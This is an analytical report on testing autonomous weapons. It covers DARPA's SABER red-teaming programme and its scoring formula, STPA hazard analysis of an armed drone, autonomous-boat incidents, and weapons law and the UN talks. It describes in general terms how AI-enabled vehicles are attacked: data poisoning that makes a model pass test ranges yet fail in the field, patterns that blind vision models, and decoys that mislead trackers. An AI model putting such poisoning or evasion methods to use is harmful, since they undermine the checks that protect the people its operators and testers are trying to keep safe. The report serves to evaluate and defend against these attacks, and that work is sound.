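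Varying the red team's access is better than giving it none, because running the same attack at several levels of access would let SABER measure how much inside knowledge matters. Programme officials and testers disagreed about this in the cyber tests GAO reviewed. Suppose an attack cuts a vehicle's speed by 50% with the weights and by 45% without them. Keeping the weights secret would then protect the vehicle very little. If the second figure were 5%, protecting the weights would be worth a lot of money, and losing a single vehicle to the enemy could be serious because the weights might be extracted from it.

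The red team does most of the adapting. It can learn from each experiment and return with better tools, but the red and blue teams won't exchange information during the tests. DARPA promises to give the blue team feedback, but making the vehicles more robust is outside the programme. SABER therefore "hardens" AI, as Sherman describes it, only indirectly, because somebody else must pay to fix the flaws. Feedback also doesn't guarantee that they will be fixed, as GAO found with ordinary weapons.

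### The two exercises

The solicitation sets a 24-month schedule, with four months of preparation, two nine-month exercises, and two months to finish the work.

| | Ground exercise | Air exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A vehicle that drives itself across country to a goal | A rotary-wing drone on a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal imaging, satellite navigation, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) | Cameras and possibly thermal imaging |
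| Red team's aim | Lower the vehicle's average speed | Lower the share of missions the drone completes |
| Months of the programme | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |

Each exercise has four experiments, each lasting about a week, in the first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing methods, which gives a baseline. It starts using the contractors' new tools in the third month. The red team has to consider several sensors at once, because a vehicle that loses its camera may still navigate by lidar.

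Data poisoning is harder to fit into such a timetable, because it works only if the blue team trains a model on the corrupted data. DARPA says it will test poisoned data but can't guarantee the blue team will use it. The solicitation's example is a model that performs poorly in one kind of environment but still does well on test ranges. If that happened to a real weapon, more tests on the same ranges wouldn't reveal the problem.

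The ground vehicles probably come from DARPA's off-road driving programme, Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency (RACER). A bidder's question assumed this, and DARPA answered without correcting it. RACER began in 2021 and produced driving software that can run on any vehicle with suitable sensors, according to *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint* (Daigle, 2026). The software would therefore be a useful target, since a weakness in it could affect many kinds of vehicle.

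### A score for the red team

DARPA measures SABER's success with a formula called the AI Red Team Effectiveness metric, or ARTE:

ARTE = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

P is the share of its normal performance that the target keeps under attack. A vehicle that slows from 20 kilometres an hour to 10 has a P of 0.5. T is the time the red team needs to prepare and deliver the attack, and C is the cost. DARPA scales all three to between 0 and 1. The three θs are weights that add up to 1 and show how much each quantity matters in a given operation. The red team wants P, T and C to be small, so a better attack has a higher ARTE.

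Hypothetical attack A is quick and cheap and halves the target's performance. Attack B, also hypothetical, does more damage but takes much longer and costs more. The last row shows the score for doing nothing.

| | P | T | C | ARTE with equal weights | ARTE with weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.33 | 2.27 |
| Attack B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 3.45 |
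| No attack | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 1.25 |

With equal weights of 1/3, the denominator for attack A is (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3 = 0.3, and 1/0.3 is 3.33. For attack B it is (0.2 + 0.8 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5, which gives 2.0. If the weight on performance rises to 0.8 and the other two fall to 0.1, the denominators become 0.44 and 0.29, and attack B ranks higher. The order changes when the weight on performance passes 0.6, if time and cost share the rest equally.

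That flexibility is deliberate, because DARPA wants to explore the trade-offs between damage, time and cost. Different enemies have different priorities. A patrol with an hour to stop a convoy would prefer attack A, while a state with years to prepare might choose B.

The last row of the table is harder to defend. With equal weights, a red team that did nothing would score 3.0 and beat attack B, which destroys 80% of the target's performance. Under those weights, an attack beats doing nothing only if the share of performance it destroys exceeds T + C. For attack B, that share is 0.8 and T + C is 1.3. DARPA presumably wouldn't count doing nothing as an attack, but this shows that equal weights can penalise an expensive attack so heavily that its success hardly matters.

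Bastian's slides call the inverse of ARTE "a proxy measure for operational security risk", but the inverse goes down as attacks get better, so it would make more sense as a measure of security. For the air exercise, the slides also list the drone's failure rate as the number to divide by its normal success rate to get P. Suppose a drone normally completes 80% of its missions and an attack cuts this to 20%. P should be 20/80, or 0.25. Using the failure rate would give 80/80, or 1, as if the attack had achieved nothing. The solicitation defines P correctly, so this may just be careless labelling.

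### Meeting the targets with cheaper attacks

The contractors' target is to raise ARTE by 10% over the baseline by the third month of each exercise, 20% by the sixth and 40% by the ninth. Suppose attack A sets the baseline and the weights are equal. The red team could meet every target without slowing the vehicle any further:

| Month | Increase over baseline | ARTE | P | T and C, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
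| 1 | Baseline | 3.33 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 10% | 3.67 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 20% | 4.00 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 9 | 40% | 4.67 | 0.5 | 0.07 |

The vehicle keeps half its speed throughout, so all the improvement comes from making the attack faster and cheaper. The red team would have to cut P from 0.5 to about 0.24 to reach the last target through damage alone.

A cheaper attack is still an advance, because an enemy can repeat it more often and against more vehicles. But the vehicle's owner needs to respond differently to a cheaper attack than to a more damaging one, and the combined score doesn't show which has happened. With the weights at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, making attack A free and instantaneous would raise its ARTE only from 2.27 to 2.5, or 10%, so contractors would gain little from just making attacks cheaper and faster. The choice of weights therefore largely determines what they will work on.

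The ARTE score also depends on how its terms are scaled. An attack that takes ten hours has a T of 0.2 if the maximum is 50 hours and 0.5 if it is 20. DARPA plans to settle the scaling procedure after the baseline experiment in each exercise, and the weights may change between exercises, so an ARTE of 4 on the ground may not be equivalent to an ARTE of 4 in the air. Publishing P, T and C separately for each attack would avoid most of these problems.

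### What an improvement would show

SABER's hypothesis is that a red team with the new tools can assess AI-enabled systems more effectively than one without them. The experiments don't test this cleanly, because by the ninth month the red team will have had both better tools and three earlier chances to study the same vehicle. Adding a second team with the same practice but only the old tools would separate the two effects. It would cost more, though, and DARPA warned bidders that the budget was limited.

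Chance could also produce some of the increase. If a hypothetical drone completes 16 of 20 missions without interference and 8 of 20 under attack, the estimate of P is 0.5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.28 to 0.89. If T and C are both 0.2 and the weights are equal, ARTE could lie anywhere between about 2.3 and 4.4. An apparent gain of 20% over the baseline of 3.33 could easily be luck. A week of outdoor testing limits how many missions the teams can fly. Average speed may need fewer runs, because each run gives a measurement instead of a pass or fail.

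Even a reliable increase in P would show that the red team had improved, not that the vehicle was safe. Suppose a very robust vehicle keeps 95% of its speed under attack, and the time and cost both start at 0.6. With equal weights, the red team could meet the 40% target by cutting both to about 0.29, even if the vehicle still kept 95% of its speed. A red team could also miss its targets because it had stopped the vehicle completely in the first month and had little room to improve. Officials deciding whether to approve a weapon would need P itself, along with the test conditions and the attackers' level of access.

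They would also need to know what kind of failure P measures. The Directive is meant to reduce unintended engagements, but the ground exercise measures speed. If an attack made a vehicle mistake a bus for a missile launcher but did not slow it down, P would stay at 1. A vehicle that stopped whenever it was unsure would score badly, even though stopping may be the safest response. Mission success is a somewhat better measure for the drone, provided the testers count a strike on the wrong target as worse than an ordinary failure.

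### Contracts, and a lack of results

Three contracts are public:

| Company | Value | Date |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | $3,888,370 | Awarded 1 February 2026 |
| Lockheed Martin | $4,699,075 | Started 1 February 2026 |
| Kitware | $4 million | Announced 4 May 2026 |

The BAE figure comes from the official award notice in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). DARPA agreed to reimburse BAE's costs instead of fixing a price because the research was too uncertain for an accurate cost estimate. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026) lists the Lockheed contract, which runs to 31 January 2028, and counts 51 bids. Kitware, a software company, is responsible for attacks in the physical world and works with a firm experienced in autonomous systems (Kitware (2026)). The three contracts total about $12.6 million. There may be others, since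 Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) said in March that more could follow.

DARPA had told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, but the programme began about three months late, in February 2026. If the solicitation's schedule is counted from then, the ground exercise would fall between June 2026 and February 2027, with three of its four experiments finished by the end of November 2026. The air exercise would run from March to November 2027. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report that any exercise has taken place.

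Secrecy, rather than delay, may explain the lack of published results. Anyone who takes part in the exercises needs a security clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication in advance. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of a successful attack would help an enemy repeat it. But DARPA could publish how much performance the vehicles kept at each level of access without describing the attacks. Otherwise, outsiders cannot tell whether laboratory studies overstate the danger, the question that justified the programme.

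The armed forces may get more out of it. DARPA hopes that organisations including the Pentagon's independent testing office, US Cyber Command and the army's office for simulation and training will take over the methods. A ready-made red team would help the testing office in particular, since the Directive doesn't specify how skilled the mock enemy should be. DARPA's longer-term aim is a software agent that studies a system's design and recommends which attacks to try. Bastian's slides list practical obstacles, including the lack of a suitable test range and of Pentagon guidelines for certifying AI red teams.

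The likely target of the ground exercise can also carry weapons. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes a demonstration at Fort Knox, Kentucky, that was part of RACER, not SABER. Four vehicles searched an area together, detected targets on their own and fired a simulated rocket at one about 300 yards away after a human operator approved the shot. Testers thought the vehicles were ready for deployment. The operator's approval is a safeguard only if the detections are accurate enough for the operator to judge the shot. A red team that tries to slow the vehicles down may never find out whether an enemy can falsify those detections.

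## Hazard analysis for failures that need no attacker

An autonomous weapon can strike the wrong target even when no enemy has interfered with it. Attack trees start from an attacker's goal, so they give analysts little reason to look for such failures. The main alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains the method for working engineers.

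STPA treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person or a program, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller uses that feedback to build a picture of the process, called its "process model". Thomas (2013) writes in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* that accidents often happen when this model is wrong.

Slides from INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, describe a spacecraft that crashed on landing. Its legs vibrated as they unfolded, and the sensors in them sent a false touchdown signal. The software shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. No part had broken. The sensors were sensitive by design, and the software reacted to a touchdown signal as its programmers intended, but the requirements did not mention the false signal. Engineers who only asked how each part might break could easily have missed the problem.

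### One drone strike in four steps

Suppose an operator is watching video from an armed drone. The drone's tracking software draws a numbered box around each moving vehicle, and the operator authorises a strike on the missile launcher in box 7. Before the drone fires, the launcher passes behind some trees, a bus comes out on the other side, and the software puts box 7 around the bus. The authorisation still applies to box 7, so the drone fires at the bus.

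In the first step of STPA, analysts define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here, the losses are the deaths of the passengers and the escape of the launcher, and the hazard is that the drone aims at a vehicle the operator hasn't authorised. The corresponding constraint on the whole system is that the drone must never aim at such a vehicle.

The second step is to draw the control structure. The operator sends authorisations and cancellations to the firing software, which sends release commands to the weapon. Feedback comes from the camera through the tracker. The firing software receives a box number and a position, and the operator sees the video with the box on it. Neither receives a signal when a box moves to a different vehicle, a gap that a careful analyst could spot from the drawing.

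The third step is to list the unsafe control actions, meaning commands that lead to a hazard in some situation. STPA has four categories, and the analysts go through all of them for every command. For the operator's authorisation, the list might look like this:

| Category | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give the command | The operator doesn't authorise a strike on a launcher that is about to fire |
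| The controller gives the command | The operator authorises a strike on a bus, having mistaken it for a launcher |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator authorises the strike after the launcher has driven into a crowd |
| The command lasts too long or ends too soon | The authorisation stays in force after the tracker has switched to another vehicle |

The last row describes the bus case. In the fourth step, the analysts look for scenarios that could cause it. An enemy might use a decoy to draw the tracker from the launcher to another vehicle, or trees might hide the launcher for a few seconds without anyone intending it. The operator may not notice either event, because the box on the screen still has the number 7.

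One design constraint covers both causes. The authorisation must lapse unless the drone can confirm that it is tracking the vehicle the operator authorised. The drone could store a picture of the launcher at the moment of authorisation, compare it with the vehicle it is tracking before firing, and ask the operator again if the two don't match. This constraint applies whatever makes the drone switch vehicles, so the engineers don't have to predict the cause. They need a further constraint for a switch after launch, because cancelling the authorisation then has no effect unless the missile can turn away.

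The constraint is hard to meet. If the comparison uses the same camera as the tracker and a similar learned model, a decoy that fools the tracker may fool the comparison too.

### Where the attack tree stops

An attack tree for the same drone might have "make the drone strike the wrong vehicle" at its root, with branches for using a decoy, forging an authorisation and breaking into the tracker's computer. The roadside trees would not appear in the diagram, because they aren't a step anyone takes towards a goal. An analyst working from it might train the tracker to ignore decoys but leave the bus in as much danger as before.

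The root of a tree doesn't have to be an attacker's goal. Safety engineers have long used fault trees, which have an unwanted event at the root and accidental causes below it. But a fault tree works best when something fails, and in this example every part may be working as its designers specified. An analyst could still add "trees hide the launcher" to a fault tree after thinking of it, and STPA's question about commands that last too long prompts the analyst to do that thinking.

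Attack trees still have an advantage over STPA because they can show which attack is cheapest, which STPA does not. Schneier's attack tree for opening a safe, for example, compares the cost of bribing someone for the combination with the cost of other attacks.

### Fifty more problems before a flight

The Pentagon's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* recommends STPA and describes a case study by Bowers and Thomas (2023), in which a team of experts applied the method to an uncrewed aircraft that a neural network would fly. The aircraft had already gone through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes but hadn't yet made its test flights. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures.

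Some of the issues concerned the handover of control between the human and the autonomous system. The procedures were sometimes ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make the handover safe might not have been safe. That is a serious fault because people would rely on the manoeuvre when something had already gone wrong.

The case shows that the mandatory processes had missed many problems. It is weaker evidence for STPA in particular, since other experts given the same extra time might have found many of them by a different method. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot study at Google that has a similar weakness. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in an online service. Google judged that an analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, but it made that judgement with hindsight.

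### STPA-Sec and a war game

STPA-Sec extends the method to security. The four steps stay the same, but in the last one analysts look for attacks as well as accidents. In *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) argue that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in intent, so repairing a flaw may prevent both. They tested the idea in a war game.

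In the game, a swarm of drones guarded the edge of a military base. An AI agent directed the swarm, and one person supervised it. The blue team applied STPA-Sec to its own design. The red team, which had only black-box knowledge of the system, worked out what any such swarm must do, including avoiding obstacles and remembering what it has to report. It then looked for commands that would be unsafe. All five responsibilities it inferred existed in the real design, so keeping the design secret would have given the defenders little protection at this stage.

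The teams listed the same four losses but ranked them differently. Blue put death and injury first, while Red started with the loss of sensitive information and put death and injury third. Three of Red's attacks aimed to stop the drones from raising an alert about an intruder:

| Attack | Blue's defence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise the intruders as friendly troops | Tags that identify friendly troops | Fails |
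| Give the intruders patterns that hide them from the vision model | Blue considered retraining the model and processing its images | Needs a practical test |
| Create ambiguous signals that draw the drone off its route | None | Succeeds |

The first verdict seems generous, because an enemy who got hold of a tag might be able to copy it.

Red thought of 21 attacks. Twenty were relevant to the real design, and ten were at least partly successful. Blue had failed to anticipate 11 of the 21 and had also missed the hazard that a drone might become uncontrollable. Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks, but since Blue missed more than half of them, the game better supports bringing in a second team. No team used a different method, so nobody can tell whether Blue would have done worse without STPA-Sec. The outcomes also appear to come from discussion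 rather than actual flights.

The game does support the claim about shared flaws. Red's list includes a collision with a building in bad weather and a sensor failure that triggers the drone's fail-safes, and either could happen without an enemy. The list also includes overwhelming the supervisor with alerts from many drones at once, which a badly designed swarm could do without any attack.

### When the operator and the machine misread each other

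Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, present a method for finding such problems while a system is still being designed. They start from a military description of decision-making as a loop in which someone observes, orients, decides and acts. The human and the machine each follow their own loop, perhaps at very different speeds. Larwood and colleagues examine every point where information passes between the two loops.

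At each point, analysts ask whether the machine's output varies when the input stays the same, changes a great deal when the input changes slightly, or gets much worse in unusual conditions. They also ask whether people will use the output as the designer intended. "Misuse" here includes relying on advice that the user doesn't understand, and "disuse" means ignoring advice that might be good.

Their invented example is an AI system that advises air traffic controllers on the order of landings. An aircraft unexpectedly asks to land, and the system recommends a new order that the controller can't understand in time. The controller may accept it anyway, which is misuse. After several such recommendations, the controller may stop reading them, which is disuse. The same fault can therefore lead to opposite mistakes, and extra training that encourages controllers to trust the system would reduce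 disuse but make misuse more likely.

Asking the same questions about the constraint on the armed drone reveals a problem. In wooded country, the drone might lose sight of the launcher 30 times an hour and ask the operator to confirm the target each time. By the twentieth request, the operator may be pressing "yes" without looking, which puts the bus in danger again. In GAO's weapon tests, operators reacted to a poor signal in the opposite way, ignoring an intrusion detector because it always showed red. Problems like the drone's are a good reason to repeat STPA after adding a safeguard, as analysts are supposed to do.

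Larwood and colleagues don't claim that their questions are exhaustive or that they replace established work on human factors. They also haven't tested the method on a real system, so its practical value is still unproven.

### Navy boats without an enemy

In May 2025 the US Navy was trying to launch 30 autonomous boats when boats began rejecting their inputs and automatically went idle. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) first reported the incident, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reprints the passage. The drifting boats became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and military personnel towed them to shore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m. Some accounts report that all 30 boats stopped, but The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* summarises the Journal's figure as "over a dozen".

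The boats relied on Lattice, autonomy software from the defence company Anduril. In a follow-up report, four sailors complained of safety violations and said that company representatives had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless somebody corrected and checked the software's configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

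*Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, by Chomsky, reports that Anduril blamed a software fault, which it said it had fixed before testing resumed. The company argued that large exercises are the right place for such problems to appear because they combine systems built on different assumptions. It admitted that "we do fail … a lot", but said the reported failures were a tiny fraction of the thousands of tests it runs each year. Anduril is right that it is better to find a fault in a test than in a battle. But its successes in other tests don't show that this one was safe for the people involved, which was the sailors' concern.

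In STPA, an order to idle is a command like any other, and it is unsafe when the boat lies in another vessel's path. This is true even though idling seems a sensible response when software can't accept a command. Directive 3000.09 similarly lets a weapon stop if it can't complete an attack within its limits. Reuters reported that an autonomous boat stalled during a test off California in July 2025, and a second autonomous boat, from a different maker, hit its side and vaulted over its deck. One possible constraint is that somebody must always be able to move a boat after its autonomy software has stopped.

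A command given at the wrong time caused an accident in June 2025. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) quotes an account of it from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. A support vessel was towing an autonomous boat out to sea when an operator on the dock accidentally released the lock on the boat's autonomy mode. The boat was programmed to stay 80 metres away from all other objects, which it could not do under tow. It sped off, swerved from side to side and capsized the support vessel. The vessel's captain, who had no means of taking control of the autonomous boat, ended up in the water, and another crew rescued him.

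Afterwards, engineers added a physical button to block an operator's accidental commands and supplied the missing feedback by making the boats show clearly which mode they were in. The button would presumably also stop an intruder who sent the same command by radio, much as one constraint covers both the decoy and the trees.

### Limits of the method

STPA can find only the problems that the analyst's model allows for. An analyst who assumed that box 7 always contained the same vehicle would draw the control structure without ever asking whether the vehicle could be switched. The Pentagon's guidebook warns that results may vary widely in quality with the skill of the people involved. Newcomers can also get stuck on the last step. This is one reason *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios that would help reviewers find gaps.

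The lists also grow quickly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a small system with five components and 20 control actions. With four categories for each action, the system could have 80 unsafe control actions, and with four scenarios for each of those, 320 scenarios. The paper proposes using language models for some of the repetitive work. That could save time, but if the control structure given to the model is incomplete, the lists it produces may be incomplete too.

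STPA doesn't rank those 320 scenarios by risk, because it produces no probabilities. The armed drone shows why engineers still need probabilities. Suppose the tracker switches vehicles in 4% of authorised strikes and the picture comparison catches 90% of the switches. In 1,000 strikes there would be 40 switches, and the drone would fire at the wrong vehicle four times. If the comparison also rejects the right vehicle 5% of the time, it would interrupt 48 of the other 960 strikes. A stricter comparison would let through fewer strikes on the wrong vehicle but interrupt more strikes on the right one. STPA supplies the constraint, but testers have to measure the rates, and somebody has to decide how many wrong strikes are acceptable.

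There is especially little evidence on learned components. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that researchers have only recently started to apply STPA to frontier AI. One of its constraints requires a developer to detect when a model's capabilities exceed what the safeguards were set up for, and then to strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. This rule would have been useful for OpenAI's security tests, but the developer still has to measure the capabilities, and Anthropic's models had already saturated some of Anthropic's best tests.

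The drone's engineers face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. They can write the constraint without knowing why the tracker confuses a bus with a launcher. But to choose a comparison that works, they have to find out when a learned model makes that mistake, which a control diagram can't show.

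## Weapons law and the UN talks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Tests supply much of the evidence for these reviews. Engineers can measure how often an armed drone confuses a bus with a missile launcher, for example, but the error rate doesn't settle whether anyone may lawfully use the drone. Similarly, a weapon that passes an adversarial test may still be unlawful, though failing one can show that it is unfit for a particular use.

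### What a reviewer needs to know

Article 36 binds only states that have joined the protocol. The United States hasn't, although Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of autonomous weapons anyway. The article prescribes no method of testing, and a state doesn't have to publish its findings.

Much of the review concerns distinction, the rule that armed forces may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A weapon is indiscriminate if its users can't aim it at a specific military objective or can't limit its effects as the law requires. Commanders can limit a weapon's effects only if they can predict them. The reviewer therefore needs to know what the sensors detect, which mistakes the weapon makes and in what conditions, how far and how long it can travel, and what makes it stop.

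The error rate from a test is only part of this. Suppose a drone attacks every vehicle its classifier labels a launcher, and in tests the classifier gives that label to 95% of launchers and 1% of buses. The table shows the expected results in three settings.

| Setting | Launchers present | Buses present | Launchers attacked | Buses attacked | Buses as a share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
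| Desert | 50 | 50 | 47.5 | 0.5 | 1% |
| Edge of a city | 5 | 2,000 | 4.75 | 20 | 81% |
| Desert, where enemy patterns raise the error on buses to 30% | 50 | 50 | 47.5 | 15 | 24% |

The classifier performs the same in the first two rows. A reviewer could approve the drone for the desert but not the city, which the words "in some or all circumstances" allow. The third row is harder because the enemy decides whether the patterns appear. An enemy who put them on civilian buses would probably be breaking the law too, but under the protocol one side's violations don't release the other from its duties towards civilians.

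The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol says that a state has to judge a weapon by its normal, expected use and needn't foresee every misuse. A programme office still has to consider decoys and hacking, because enemy interference is a normal condition of war rather than a misuse of the weapon. A test without an adaptive opponent reproduces conditions in which the weapon may never have to work. Adding laboratory attacks doesn't fully solve the problem, because they may succeed more or less often than attacks in the field.

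The protocol also sets no permitted error rate. A strike on a bus isn't automatically unlawful if the commander took all feasible precautions and made an honest mistake. A red team's report can change that judgement, because a commander who has read that a certain pattern makes the drone attack buses can hardly call the next such strike unforeseeable.

Sensors don't capture some of the facts that decide whether a strike is lawful. Laurent Gisel, who heads the weapons unit at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gave examples in an interview carried by Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*. A soldier might surrender after someone activates a weapon but before it fires. A weapon that searches for enemy radars might dive at one mounted on infrastructure that civilians also use. Testers could stage a surrender and see whether the weapon stops its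 attack, but a weapon that detected radars perfectly would still attack the one on shared infrastructure.

### Which weaknesses come with autonomy

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) examined hacking and autonomous weapons in 2017. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, Vignard distinguished the weaknesses that autonomous weapons share with other weapons from those that are unique to them or especially serious in them.

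| Weakness | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| A software flaw recurs in every weapon of the same class | Shared |
| Commercial components contain errors or hidden ways in | Shared |
| An enemy jams communications or destroys electronics with a pulse | Shared |
| Operators who have lost contact can't tell whether an enemy has compromised the weapon | Particular or worse |
| A long deployment gives an enemy time to find a flaw, perhaps with no means of repairing it remotely | Particular or worse |
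| Nobody can explain why a learned system made a decision | Particular or worse |
| Operators get used to surprising behaviour and overlook sabotage | Particular or worse |
| False sensor data or corrupted training data mislead the system | Particular or worse |

The two groups overlap. Many ordinary missiles also fly without contact, and Vignard notes that a shared software flaw may go unnoticed for longer when the operators are further from the weapon. The GAO tests of ordinary US weapons are good evidence for the first group. UNIDIR drew on an expert meeting, interviews and published cases but tested no weapons itself, so its second group is better read as a list of things to test.

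The distinction can still matter because risk grows with deployment time. Suppose an enemy has a 2% chance each day of finding a usable flaw in a weapon within its reach. The chance is about 0.5% over a six-hour flight, but about 70% if the weapon waits at sea for 60 days (1 − 0.98⁶⁰). A review based on a week of attacks would underestimate the risk to the weapon at sea, even if the red team was as skilled as the enemy.

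Vignard also describes a failure that can happen without an attacker. Two booksellers' pricing programs once reacted to each other until a biology textbook that normally cost less than $40 was on sale for over $23 million, though neither program had malfunctioned. Autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict in a similar way, or two systems in the same army could clash, and an enemy might deliberately provoke such interactions. A state that reviews its weapons one at a time could approve both systems without seeing how they interact.

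The study's most awkward case for Article 36 is a weapon that keeps learning after deployment, because the version in use is no longer the one that was reviewed. Vignard went further and wrote that there was no way at the time to test and verify that a system based on neural networks would perform as requested. Testing can't guarantee that it will, but Vignard's claim is too sweeping, because testers can estimate how often a fixed network fails under stated conditions. They can't do this in advance for a network that will change.

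### Principles and drafts

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* dates the first mandate for talks to 2013. In 2016, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) and, according to Vignard, noted that the risks of cyber operations against these weapons needed further consideration.

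In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, which aren't legally binding. Two of them concern methods that security engineers use. Under one, states developing or acquiring autonomous weapons should consider physical security and other safeguards, "including cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing", and the risk of terrorists acquiring the weapons. Under the other, risk assessment and mitigation should be part of design, development, testing and deployment. Together they come close to recommending a threat model, but neither recommends testing the weapon by attacking it.

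The next important document was the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), a draft that the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, revised over several sessions. The 18 December version prohibits using such a weapon if its users can't anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. States "should" conduct legal reviews, repeat them after modifications that significantly affect targeting, and carry out testing that includes "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". They should also ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters, including through real-time learning, without human intervention. That would limit the problem of weapons changing in ways their legal reviews didn't cover.

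The draft doesn't mention hacking or spoofing. A realistic simulation of war should include an adversary, but a state could satisfy the draft's wording by simulating only rain, darkness and heavy traffic. In that respect, the draft is weaker than the 2019 principles.

Language on predictability kept appearing in and disappearing from the negotiating text. At a meeting in January 2026, some participants complained that previously agreed language had disappeared, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. It was back in the July draft. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomed one paragraph requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and others requiring tests in "realistic and variable operational environments". UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated 3 September. The group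 adopted its final report the following night, without the references to any of the four qualities.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames some states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text. It says the final version also dropped references to design and development, but doesn't list testing among the deletions. Robert in den Bosch said at a meeting in September that the agreed measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that users can understand a weapon's anticipated effects, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

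Losing the predictability requirement matters in practice because a state can fulfil a duty to test even if the weapon fails the trials. Under a duty to make targeting predictable and reliable, the weapon's targeting must actually meet that standard. The July wording set no numerical threshold for "adequately" predictable, but it would at least have given a reviewer a reason to reject a weapon that had completed every test and performed badly.

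According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye said it understood the "must" in the report's paragraph on legal reviews to reflect only each state's existing obligations. Türkiye, like the US, is not a party to Additional Protocol I. It also said that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, so a red team from another country couldn't use the report to demand white-box access.

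At the same session, in den Bosch recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09 depends instead on intended use. If testers found that such a weapon could select and engage targets by itself, they would have a good argument that it counts as autonomous under the Geneva definition.

### The outcome in November

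The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the governmental experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The experts' mandate, as reported, sets no standard for testing. Article 36 therefore remains the main international rule on checking these weapons before use, and it still doesn't bind states that haven't joined the protocol.

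The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents. Brazil, Austria and five other states had formally proposed treaty negotiations. In October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough.

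Supporters could take the treaty to a forum that decides by vote. Russia told the September meeting that discussing these weapons elsewhere would be counterproductive. Russia has an interest in keeping its veto, but a treaty that the largest military powers didn't join would leave many of the weapons outside its testing rules.

### Would a good test record be enough?

Russia says that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI and that it has seen no convincing argument for further restrictions. It also says that such weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The United States has put more weight on testing. The non-binding political declaration on military AI that it launched in 2023 calls for "appropriate and rigorous testing" throughout a system's life.

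Critics sometimes underrate the case for relying on tests and reviews. Soldiers and unguided shells are unpredictable too, and the law doesn't ban them for that. In a United Nations transcript, one delegation argued that the legal standard is "prospective and not of perfect prediction". If an autonomous weapon hit fewer civilians than the alternatives in honest tests designed to make it fail, banning it could lead to more civilian deaths. But this argument depends on the tests meeting that standard, and the state that wants the weapon usually runs them in secret.

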